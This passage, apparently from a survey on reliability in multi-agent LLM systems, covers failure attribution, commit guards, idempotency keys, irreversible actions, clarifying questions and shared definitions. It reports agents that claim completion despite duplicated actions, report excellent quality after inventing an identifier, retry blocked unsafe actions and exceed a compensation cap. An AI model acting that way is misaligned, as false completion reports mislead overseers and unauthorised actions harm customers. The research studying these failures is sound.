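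All three methods did worse on longer logs, and in runs of more than 90 steps they found the right step close to 0% of the time. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 13.8% on the hand-built system when it read step by step, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o. An approximate location may be enough to help an engineer. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the mistake, reading the whole log succeeded 43.1% of the time.

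The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many failures. On the hand-built system, all three correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often. This could help a company decide which agent to examine, but combining results won't help if a method consistently overlooks one kind of mistake, as it might with errors in steps that look correct.

Researchers have since made both the methods and the tests more demanding. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) includes a comparison with AgenTracer, a small model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with the faulty step marked. *BLADE* (October 2026) used an extended benchmark, Who&When Pro, which includes debating agents, agents in a pipeline, and both natural and planted failures. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mostly withholds the right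 answer from the model, because people investigating a real failure often don't have it. Newer models may also be much better at the task than GPT-4o was. EAIR's GPT-5.6 Sol auditor is encouraging, though it also had the organisation's policies to check against.

The correct answer in these tests is still one agent and one mistaken step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise defines the target as the earliest step whose error made the system fail. The original Who&When also assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, which rules out races between agents. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a method could trace the shop's failure.

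### Comparing repeated runs

Another approach is to run the same task several times and look for the point where the runs start to differ. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual tool for this, developed after six months of conversations with five developers. The developers first compared the information each run had gathered by a given stage. They didn't want to compare runs action by action, because two runs can reach the same result through different actions.

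InconLens divides runs into "information nodes", points where the system has enough information to move on, such as "extracted the database schema". Software suggests the nodes from the logs, and a developer can make them broader or narrower. The developer can then see which runs reached each node and with what result, and open the original log entries for that node.

The tool could work well for tracing divergent readings of an instruction. If the shop ran "refund recent orders" ten times and made "decided which dates count as recent" a node, the node might show that seven runs used the last 30 days and three used the billing period. Yan and colleagues tested the tool with a case study and expert interviews, but did not measure how often it found the right cause. The tool covers only systems in which a central agent directs the others.

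Repeated runs are less helpful for tracing failures caused by stale information. If the shop repeats the refund when no van is leaving, all ten runs may succeed. To reproduce the failure, the test also has to repeat the warehouse's update between the lookup and the payment, and the agents' logs don't contain that update.

### What a trace has to record

Zhu recommends replacing ordinary event logs with "decision traces", which record what an agent planned, why, what context it considered, which policy allowed the action and what happened. These traces would help with divergent readings but wouldn't be enough for stale information, because a full record of what the refund agent saw would still show "not shipped".

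To tell the two faults apart, the trace needs a few more details, and some of them have to come from the shop's database rather than from the agents:

| What to record | Example from the shop | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source, version and time of each read | Order record, version 7, read at 10:00 | What the agent knew, and since when |
| Version and time just before each action | Version 8 at 10:05 | Whether the record had changed |
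| Which reads the action relied on | The refund relied on the 10:00 lookup | Which changes could have mattered |
| Definition used, with its version | Refund policy, version 3 | Whether the agents had the same rules |
| Reading adopted | "Recent" means 11 May to 10 June | Whether they understood the rules in the same way |

If the version changed between the read and the action, the investigator can compare the two versions to see whether the change mattered. Here, version 8 recorded the shipment, and the shop doesn't refund shipped orders, so the cause is stale information. The old copy would have been harmless if version 8 had only corrected the customer's phone number. If the record didn't change but the agents used different dates for "recent", the cause is a divergent reading. If one agent used version 3 of the policy and the other used version 4, the cause is a stale instruction. If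 the record versions, dates and policy versions all match, the investigator should look for another cause, such as an invented fact.

Version numbers are more reliable than times alone, since two computers' clocks can disagree by more than the gap being measured. The definition should also cover the database's own fields, because otherwise a trace could show an up-to-date "not shipped" without showing what the warehouse means by it.

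The agent's reading of an instruction is the hardest detail to record. An agent can't report an ambiguity it didn't detect, and the most common misalignment in MAST was an action that contradicted the agent's own reasoning. Recording what the agent passes to its tools is safer. If the refund agent searches for orders from 1 June onwards, those dates show the reading it acted on, whatever it wrote beforehand. The support agent's promise to the customer is harder to check this way because it may be only a sentence in a chat, with no dates.

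## Checks that stop an action based on old information

After a bad refund, the shop's trace can show that the order changed from version 7 to version 8 while the refund agent was still relying on version 7. A commit guard compares the agent's version with the current one immediately before payment, when it can still block the refund. Most guards for agents build on techniques that database engineers have used for decades.

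### Techniques from databases

Here is how each technique would work in the shop:

| Technique | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Validation at commit | The software notes everything the refund agent reads, including version 7 of the order. | When the agent finishes, the database finds version 8 and rejects the agent's changes. |
| Compare-and-swap | The agent reads the status "not shipped". | The database changes the status to "refunded" only if it is still "not shipped". |
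| Lock | The agent locks the order before reading it. | The warehouse can't ship the parcel until the agent releases the lock. |
| Lease | The agent locks the order for two minutes. | If the agent crashes, the lock expires and the warehouse can carry on. |
| Idempotency key | The agent requests an $80 refund with the key R-52 and gets no reply. | It repeats the request with the same key, and the payment system returns the first result instead of paying twice. |
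| Compensating step | The agent pays the refund. | The shop discovers that the parcel has left and charges the customer $80 again. |

Engineers also call validation at commit "optimistic concurrency control", because each job proceeds as if nothing will conflict with it. A compare-and-swap tests a value and changes it in one operation, so no other write can happen between the test and the change. Locks prevent the conflict in advance, but they make other jobs wait. A lease, which is a lock with a time limit, can run out while a slow agent is still working, so the database should also confirm at the moment of writing that the lease is valid.

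An idempotency key keeps a repeated request from taking effect twice, and a compensating step tries to repair damage after it happens, but neither detects old information.

In SQL, the language of most databases, the shop's guard could be two lines long:

```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = true
WHERE id = 1042 AND shipped = false AND refunded = false;
```

If the warehouse has already recorded the shipment, no order matches and the command changes nothing. The warehouse needs a similar condition so that it can't ship a refunded order. The payment can then safely follow a few seconds later, because the parcel can't leave in the meantime.

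### One snapshot, three checks

The hard part is choosing what the guard should compare. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is preparing to promote a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of some data the official one. The agent has read version 17 of the snapshot's record, which shows that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion.

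A global check blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed since the agent's reading. A version check blocks it only if the snapshot's own record has changed. A condition check tests the facts that make promotion safe, including whether the data are intact, regardless of version numbers.

| Change before the promotion | Version afterwards | Global check | Version check | Condition check |
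|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails a new validation | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone adds an audit note to the record | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere | 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The audit note and the failed validation each raise the version from 17 to 18, so a version check gives the same result for both, even though only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

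### Testing the checks

Zheng and colleagues tested these guards in September on sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and revoking an expired access right. They built the operations on the PostgreSQL database. In each trial, a script requested the correct operation, and in most trials another program then changed something. The researchers timed harmful changes to occur between the agent's last check and its write.

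The table gives unsafe writes and safe completions as shares of all 3,520 trials per guard. The middle column covers only the 1,600 trials with a harmless change.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global check | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
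| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

A trial counted as a safe completion if the end result was valid, even if the other program had done the work. This is how the condition check could exceed 54.5%.

The 45.5% is 5/11, the share of trials in which the researchers made a harmful change, so it does not estimate how often real agents go wrong. Similarly, the version check blocked 80% of harmless changes because four in five of them raised the record's version. The version check would score better in a system with fewer routine updates.

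To test whether the results held for requests from real models, the researchers collected 3,456 proposals from Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. They replayed the same saved proposals under every guard, so that randomness in the models could not cause differences between guards. Without a guard, 39.3% of writes were unsafe, and the guards ranked in the same order as before. The models' stated confidence hardly distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones, and in 87% of proposals it fell in the top tenth of the scale.

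All three models were small and open. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, behaved similarly, but the study included no frontier models. The workload was synthetic, with scripted changes and a database on a local machine.

Checking first and writing separately did no better than having no guard when the researchers forced a change between the check and the write. It did much better when changes arrived at random times while agents "thought" for up to 0.3 seconds. Under the heaviest load of harmful changes, unguarded writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. With the separate check, the rate never exceeded 0.2% under any load, because the gap between check and write was so short. A shop that can't modify its payment system would therefore still gain a lot from one last lookup before acting, though a remote payment service would leave a longer gap than a local database.

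### The price of a cautious check

The simple model of random changes shows how much a version check can cost. Suppose that changes of any kind reach an order at an average rate μ, that a share h of them are harmless, and that the check-to-act gap is τ. If harmful changes don't reverse themselves, the two guards block an action with these probabilities:

P(version check blocks) = 1 − e^(−μτ)

P(condition check blocks) = 1 − e^(−(1 − h)μτ)

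With one change every ten minutes, a five-minute gap and 80% of changes harmless, the version check blocks 39% of refunds and the condition check blocks 9.5%. The version check would therefore send about 30 in every 100 refunds back to the agent even though nothing important had changed.

In the randomly timed trials, the difference between the checks grew with the share of harmless changes. When 16 programs were making changes and 70% of those changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition check, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the global check.

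### Unsafe actions that still get through

A version check works only if it compares the record's current version with the version the model actually read. In one variant, the model supplied the expected version as a field in its proposal, which let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of the replayed decisions. For example, a model might read version 17 but enter 18 in its proposal. If a failed validation then raises the record to version 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes ahead.

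All of the 4.9% came from Phi-4-mini, which gave a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. When the surrounding program recorded the version at the time of reading, no unsafe writes occurred. Larger models may copy version numbers more reliably, but there is little reason to give them that task.

A condition check depends on someone having listed every condition. Zheng and colleagues found that 8.0% of replayed decisions led to unsafe writes when they removed the permission condition, and 4.0% did when they removed the check for whether the operation had already happened.

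The tests also included five hazards that the declared conditions did not cover, such as granting access after the approval had expired or promoting a snapshot when someone had just promoted a newer one. The condition check missed all five in every trial. The global and version checks caught the three that changed the record. These included the expired approval, but only because the test wrote the expiry into the record. In a real system, an approval can expire without any write for a version check to detect.

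All three guards missed the other two hazards, which involved data stored elsewhere. In one, an agent was about to delete a file that nothing referred to when a new job started using it. The job's reference to the file was in another table, so the file's own record did not change.

The researchers tried to repair this case by having the delete command also check for references. That worked when the new reference was already in the database. When another program was still saving the reference as the deletion began, all 100 deletions in the test went through, because the command was using data from before the save finished. Requiring both programs to take the same lock first fixed the problem. The lock raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

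Permissions are often stored in a different system from the data, so a permission can also be revoked between the check and the write. When the software checked authorisation in a separate service and then wrote to the database, 9.1% of writes in the forced races were unsafe, which matches the share of trials in which someone revoked the permission. With random timing, the rate was at most 0.5%. To prevent these unsafe writes, the database would have to confirm the permission as part of the write, for example by checking a token that the other service can cancel.

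### What the agent does after a block

When a guard blocks an action, the wording of its message to the agent makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models one of four messages in 1,839 cases where a guard had blocked an action that would have been unsafe to repeat.

| Message to the agent | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
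| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

Naming the exact condition lowered the retry rate by only 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. Most of the improvement came from giving the agent current information and explaining that a condition had failed. Individual models also varied widely around the average. With the least helpful message, Llama-3.2-3B tried again 96.5% of the time and Phi-4-mini 21.8%.

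These retries are most dangerous with a version check. A condition check would block the second attempt for the same reason as the first. But once the agent has read version 18, a version check will let it promote that version even though the snapshot has failed validation, so the agent has to notice the failure in the new reading itself.

### Three designs for larger workflows

The guards described so far protect a single write. Other systems from 2026 are designed to protect longer workflows, and they differ in what they check and when.

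*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ATR, a system from Huawei that records which facts and conditions justify each pending action. Suppose the refund limit is £100, and an agent proposes an £80 refund for a defective product and waits for approval. If the customer's display name changes, ATR updates the name and keeps the refund. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can still go ahead. If someone corrects the record to show no defect, the agent has to plan again. If the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already paid, ATR blocks the refund.

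ATR rechecks only the conditions that a change could affect. It then passes the version of the record it checked to the target system, which rejects the write if the record has changed since. ATR gave the intended answer in all 210,000 test runs. However, the runs repeated only 15 cases, used rules the developers wrote, and involved no language model.

The tests also exposed weak points similar to those in the snapshot study. When the refund policy was in a different system and changed at the last moment, a check on the order alone let through all 100 invalid refunds. Checking the policy's version in the same operation stopped all 100. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the recorded links between facts and actions, about 10% of the unsafe actions got through.

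MasuGate is designed for limits that several agents share. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent nine of its ten daily credits. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, from different accounts. If the software checks both requests at the same time, both pass, and the team will have spent eleven credits. A version check on each account would not catch this, because the agents change different accounts and conflict only through the team's total.

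MasuGate locks the team's budget while it applies the policy and makes the transfer, so it would refuse whichever request came second. In a test with 256 requests and enough budget for 50, it approved exactly 50. Cedar, an existing policy engine that received the spending total along with each request, approved about 81. The same approach could enforce the $40 compensation cap that agents in the EAIR simulation often exceeded. It would work only if every payment went through MasuGate, since payments made another way would not be counted.

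*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that controls when a group of related actions may become final. Once the group is complete, Atomix waits until earlier work on the same records has finished. If that work changed something the agent had read, the agent has to start again.

| Design | What it checks | When it checks | What developers must supply |
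|---|---|---|---|
| ATR | Whether the reasons for a pending action still hold | After relevant changes and just before the action | Every condition and the facts behind it |
| MasuGate | Whether policies and shared limits allow the action | During the write, with the relevant data locked | The shared data that each policy and action uses |
| Atomix | Whether earlier conflicting work has finished and the agent's readings still hold | Before a group of actions becomes final | What each tool touches and whether its effects are reversible |

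For the shop's single refund, the two-line database command would be simpler than any of the three. ATR becomes more useful when an approval takes hours and many details change in the meantime, and MasuGate becomes more useful when many agents draw on one budget. All three depend on developers to describe the workflow correctly, and if the developers leave something out, an unsafe action can go unchecked.

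### Repeating a request safely

An agent can also have old information about its own actions. If it requests a refund and gets no reply, the refund may have failed, may have succeeded, or may still be on its way.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and support tickets, with instructions to do everything exactly once. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. When the request was still on its way, this check found nothing, so they sent another and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs, although the agent saw only an ordinary success message.

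An agent can't tell a delayed request from a lost one until the delayed request arrives, however carefully it checks. Any rule that makes it resend lost requests will therefore make it resend delayed ones too, unless it waits longer than the longest possible delay.

When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs and lengthened the average run to 50 simulated minutes. When software attached idempotency keys automatically, runs with the same varying delays succeeded 94% of the time and took a minute and a half.

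Offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults tested, without any change to the models. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. Agents rarely noticed their mistakes. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, they reported that they had completed the task.

The choice of key matters too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes one from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a rounded time. This protects against a quick retry by the same agent. But the keys will differ if the support agent and the refund agent both pay the same refund, or if one agent retries after the rounded time has changed. A key based on the order and the purpose of the payment would cover both cases.

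A key can ensure that the customer receives the $80 only once, but a condition check is still needed to confirm that the parcel is in the warehouse. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that combines the two protections. It issues a single-use permission that lapses if the relevant policy or record changes, and it returns the stored receipt if a completed request is repeated exactly.

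### Actions that nobody can undo

If a guard fails or a later step goes wrong, the only option left is to undo what has already happened. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes sagas, a technique that splits a long job into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that reverses it. The paper warns against leaving the details to a language model, which may pass the wrong information to the reversing operation.

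Even a correct reversal may not restore the original situation. If the shop charges the customer $80 again, the card issuer may decline the payment, and the customer will have seen both transactions. Li therefore counted a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent later refunded it.

Some actions cannot be reversed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that "an email sent cannot be unsent". It sorts actions by whether software can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the irreversible ones.

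Software can hold an email back until everything before it is settled, which is useful because a database can't stop an email that has left the mail server. Atomix does this with emails, bank transfers and physical actions. The agent receives a note that the message is queued, and Atomix sends it only when the whole group of actions becomes final. *Cordon* (2026) also delays outside effects until it has validated the job, and offers true rollback only for local data that it can restore.

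Mohammadi and colleagues tested systems on 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because an earlier step had failed. Atomix held back all 500. A system that relied on reversing earlier steps sent 400, and one that restarted from saved checkpoints sent 200. All of these systems delivered all 500 valid emails. But when the researchers wrongly labelled email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

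Holding messages back doesn't work when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. It also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If the shop has to email the customer and pay a supplier, the payment may fail after the email has gone out. Only the outside services could prevent this, by agreeing to confirm or cancel both actions together.

### Waiting, locking and reading again

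The check itself adds almost no overhead. In the PostgreSQL tests, the condition check took a median of 0.19 milliseconds and the version check took 0.10. More overhead comes from making other agents wait and from repeating work after a conflict.

Lyu and Zhang measured locking and end-of-task checks on the ten pairs of conflicting tasks they used to test CoAgent. When each agent locked what it read or wrote until it had finished, trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks. In a deadlock, two agents each wait for something the other has locked, so the software has to stop one and undo its work. With locking, the pairs finished only 4% faster than agents working one after the other. When agents ran freely and restarted after a failed check at the end, they were 7% slower than working in turn and used 83% more tokens.

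Agents make these problems worse by reading widely. An agent that reads a whole project before changing one file either locks everything it has read or risks having to restart when any of it changes. Yang and colleagues suggest controlling access to smaller units, such as functions instead of whole files, so that fewer agents conflict.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found less overhead from checking at the end than Lyu and Zhang did. It increased token use by about 8% on one set of tasks and did not clearly increase it on the others. Locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies probably differ because Khan's agents had to repeat only a single piece of writing after a conflict, while Lyu and Zhang's had to restart an entire task.

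Human approval adds the longest waits. If the shop locks a budget while a manager decides, nobody else can spend from it. If it checks the budget again only after the approval, the money may be gone. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, a competing transfer always arrived during the wait, and every approved transfer then failed its second check. When MasuGate reserved the money at the time of the request, it refused competing requests immediately, and every approved transfer went through. But a reservation ties up money that the manager may decide not to spend. The extra bookkeeping also slowed other work. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during a one-second approval period, compared with 18.0% when the software only checked again.

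Agents in CoAgent avoid some of this waste by repairing only the affected work. In one test, an agent copied a service's settings to prepare a trial version while another agent was correcting a fault in those settings. With a check at the end, the first agent had to throw away about 32 seconds of work. With CoAgent, it received notice of the correction while it was still working and fixed the copy in 6.4 seconds. This speed depends on the agent correctly judging whether a notice affects its task, which it failed to do in five of 100 trials.

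## Ways to give agents the same reading of an instruction

A commit guard can confirm that an order from 20 May has not shipped, but not whether the order counts as "recent". Someone has to define the word and give both agents the definition. The least restrictive remedies let an agent interpret the instruction and ask when it is unsure, while stricter ones limit what it can say or do.

### Clarifying questions

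The refund agent could ask the manager whether "recent" means the last 30 days or the current billing period, and wait for the answer before paying. The answer has to reach the support agent too, or the two will still disagree. The refund agent also has to ask someone who knows, because another agent, such as the support agent, may only guess.

The rule for repeating a lookup works for questions too. If the agent's preferred reading is right with probability p, a wrong reading costs L, and a question that settles the matter costs c, asking is worthwhile when:

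(1 − p) × L > c

If the agent is 80% sure about an $80 refund, guessing costs $16 on average. If a question takes $2 of the manager's time, the agent should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) follows a similar principle, in which the agent asks only when the answer is expected to make the user's goal clearer and improve the agent's next actions. But an agent that has not noticed the second reading will treat its own as 100% certain and never ask.

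Agents often fail to ask for clarification even when their instructions tell them to. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. In 45 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one target, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two. Agents changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs on these tasks, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 10.6% for standalone targets and 76.1% for targets that were part of something larger, such as an email thread or a series of meetings. Some requests may have been clearer than intended, since human reviewers agreed that a question was necessary in only 10 of the 13 they examined.

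*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier studies with similar results. In one, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. In another, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations got longer.

### What asking gains

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (April 2026) measured how much worse agents perform when they have to find the gaps themselves. The researchers put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered a question only if it was about one of those gaps. The table shows results for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

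| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The researchers chose tasks that agents almost never solved by guessing, so ordinary work would probably show a smaller drop.

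Across both kinds of task, 44% to 74% of the questions did not concern a real gap. Not all of these were needless, because the simulated colleague also rejected questions that were too broad. *LHAW* (2026) defines unnecessary questions more narrowly, as those whose answers are already in the task.

The timing of the answer matters as well. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and supplied it at fixed points during the run, whether or not the agent had asked. On a set of short tasks that involved calling tools, the share solved in at least one of three attempts was:

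| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The goal column is based on only 18 combinations of task and model. Gulati and colleagues conclude that getting an answer in the second half of a run is worse than getting none, but their results don't always support this. On code repairs, learning the goal 90% of the way through a run still raised success from 46% to 71%.

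They also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask for the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task was missing information, so asking in 52% of sessions isn't evidence that its questions were unnecessary. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions, 3% compared with 11%.

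An agent can't ask about everything at the start, so it makes more sense to settle the goal first and ask about details as they come up. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

Agents' questions help least when constraints are missing. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers to the questions agents asked would raise success rates by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about three when the constraints were missing or ambiguous. Agents rarely asked about constraints. The surrounding program also affected how often agents asked questions. They asked in 26.6% of runs in a program called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three.

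Better prompts may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked vague questions. They trained a small model, rewarding it for asking at the right time and for asking questions whose answers made the correct result more likely. The small model outperformed the best existing method they tested, which used a larger model. Trinh and colleagues also improved a model through training, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks.

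### Repeating the instruction back

An agent that has missed an ambiguity can still reveal its reading by describing what it is about to do and waiting for confirmation. The description has to be worded differently from the original instruction. A manager would approve "I will refund recent orders" without learning which dates the agent had chosen, but "I will refund 214 orders placed from 11 May to 10 June" lets the manager see that the dates are wrong.

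Asking a person to confirm works only if they know what the instruction meant and read the message carefully. Waiting for a reply also lengthens the check-to-act gap, so the shop would still need a commit guard when the agent pays.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tests the effect of requiring user confirmation, using three models on 115 tasks. The requirement cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points. The benchmark does not simulate a full conversation, so some of the unfinished tasks might have been completed if a user had been able to confirm. Having the agent write a structured preview of each change reduced task completion less, but clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one of the three models.

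### Passing the full context

The shop could also pass on the manager's original words and the earlier messages with every handoff. The refund agent would then know that the pricing mistake began on 3 June, and could read "recent" as the support agent did. In Mediratta and colleagues' coding experiment, letting parallel agents see each other's requests helped much more on conflicting tasks than giving them a message channel did. Having one agent handle both the promise and the refund would also prevent a mismatch, though that agent could still misread the manager.

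Giving agents the full context restores details that a handoff dropped, but it can't supply a decision that nobody made. If the manager never explained what "recent" meant, both agents will have the same ambiguous text. The high scores with full information in Trinh and colleagues' test depended on someone having written down the missing facts.

A longer context can also contain instructions that clash. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which one instruction outranks another. For example, a developer's standing instruction is to output the number 1, but a user tells the agent to output 2.

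Their method, published in September 2025, has three steps. The first scores how well an agent keeps to its role. A language model rates the agent from 1 to 5 on how well it pursues the assigned goal, stays in its role, respects the limits of its knowledge and obeys explicit constraints, and the four ratings are averaged.

In the second step, Wan and colleagues looked for the part of the model that handles conflicting instructions. They compared how its attention heads, which determine how strongly each piece of text draws on earlier pieces, behaved with and without a conflict. The heads that changed most were concentrated in the middle layers, around layers 18 to 23 in the two models they examined. In the third step, they trained small additions to those layers and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training favoured whichever of two responses had the higher role score.

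The method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each in four multi-agent systems and on four sets of questions. The role score rose in 31 of the 32 comparisons, by an average of 0.69 points. Accuracy rose in 29, but the average gain was only 1.4 percentage points, and in 17 comparisons it changed by less than one point. The largest accuracy gain was from 29.2% to 34.8%, for Llama with the AutoGen system on medical questions.

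That 5.6-point gain is in correct answers to medical questions, though Wan and colleagues present it as better compliance with the order of priority. The role score is closer to what they wanted to improve, but a rise is unsurprising because the training rewarded high scores. The method also requires one instruction to outrank the other. If two managers of equal rank give the shop's agents opposite orders, a person has to choose which order applies.

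### Shared definitions with version numbers

A shared vocabulary gives agents one place to look up what a term means. The shop's entry might read "recent order, version 4: placed in the current billing period", and each handoff would include the term and its version. If the support agent still had version 3, the software could detect the mismatch before either agent acted.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a system of this kind, developed at Siemens for factories. Factories need one because the same temperature sensor may be called "TT-4201" by the process engineers, "%IW64" in the control program and "ReflowZone4" in the production software. Without a shared vocabulary, an agent may treat these names as three different sensors.

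When an agent calls a tool, the system checks the supplied identifier against the vocabulary. If the identifier isn't there, the system rejects the call and returns the valid options. Otherwise, it attaches the vocabulary's version number and information about that item to the result, such as its possible faults and the certificates its operators need. All agents in a session have to use the same version.

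In May 2026, Chethan tested this with Qwen3-32B and 72 routine questions about six simulated operations, including an aerospace factory and a warehouse. The model answered every question twice, once with tools that accepted any text as an identifier and once with tools that accepted only entries from the vocabulary. With free text, it invented 31 identifiers (43%) and got 14 correct results (19%). With the vocabulary, it invented none and got all 72 right.

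An invented identifier can be hard to notice. During development, an agent searched for problems at "BOND-1", a plausible name for a bonding station whose real identifier was S4. The search found nothing, so the agent reported that quality was excellent, but the station had the most defect reports on the line that week.

The paper reports the free-text results inconsistently. Its table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, but the text attributes the 27 to those identifiers. If the text is right, the table does not account for 27 questions. The comparison also used the weakest possible alternative, and Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of valid identifiers would probably have prevented most of the errors.

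Rejecting unknown identifiers ensures that no invented one reaches the database, but the model can still choose the wrong identifier, because S3 and S4 are both valid. The experiment gives good evidence that this method prevents invented identifiers. It gives only weak evidence about divergent readings because, although the model chose correctly every time, none of the questions was deliberately ambiguous.

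Using one version of a shared definition throughout a session keeps the agents consistent with each other, but that version can go stale. If a session began on 4 June and lasted a week, both agents would still apply version 3 of the refund policy after version 4 replaced it on 5 June, and so would agree on the wrong refunds. Checking the policy's version just before each payment would catch this.

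A definition can go out of date without anyone editing it. If the factory moves bonding from S4 to S6, the entry for S4 becomes false while its version number stays the same, so someone has to be responsible for reviewing the entries. Chethan estimates that a vocabulary takes four to eight hours to write, after up to three days of research, but the simulated operations had only 6 to 14 stations. Real plants can have thousands of pieces of equipment, and two departments may not agree on what "cycle time" means.

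### Typed messages and closed lists of actions

A typed message has named fields that accept only certain kinds of value, so software can reject one with a missing date or text where a number should be. A closed list of actions also limits what the agent can do. On GitHub's blog, Davis gives the example of telling agents to "analyze this issue and help the team take action". One agent might close the issue, while others might assign it, escalate it or do nothing. Davis recommends making every agent choose from a short list, in this case asking for more information, assigning the issue, closing it as a duplicate or taking no action. Software rejects any other response, then has the agent try again or passes the case on.

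The list doesn't prevent an agent from choosing badly, for example by closing an issue that only looks like a duplicate. Davis draws on GitHub's experience and gives no measurements.

For the shop, the most useful change might be a refund tool with no way to say "recent":

```
{ "action": "refund_orders",
  "placed_from": "2026-06-01",
  "placed_to": "2026-06-10",
  "definition": "recent order, version 4" }
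```

This form makes each agent commit to dates, which ordinary code can compare before anyone promises or pays anything. If each agent independently had an 80% chance of choosing the usual reading and a 20% chance of choosing the unusual one, the comparison would catch the 32% of cases in which they disagree but miss the 4% in which both choose the unusual reading.

### Valid messages with the wrong meaning

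Agents from different companies can exchange typed messages only if they follow the same protocol, a set of rules for connecting and communicating. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026) analyses 18 protocols. It distinguishes between delivering a message, giving it a format both sides can process, and making sure both sides understand it the same way. Most of the protocols handle delivery and format well but leave much of the shared understanding to developers.

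The table shows their assessment of three protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other, and Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats.

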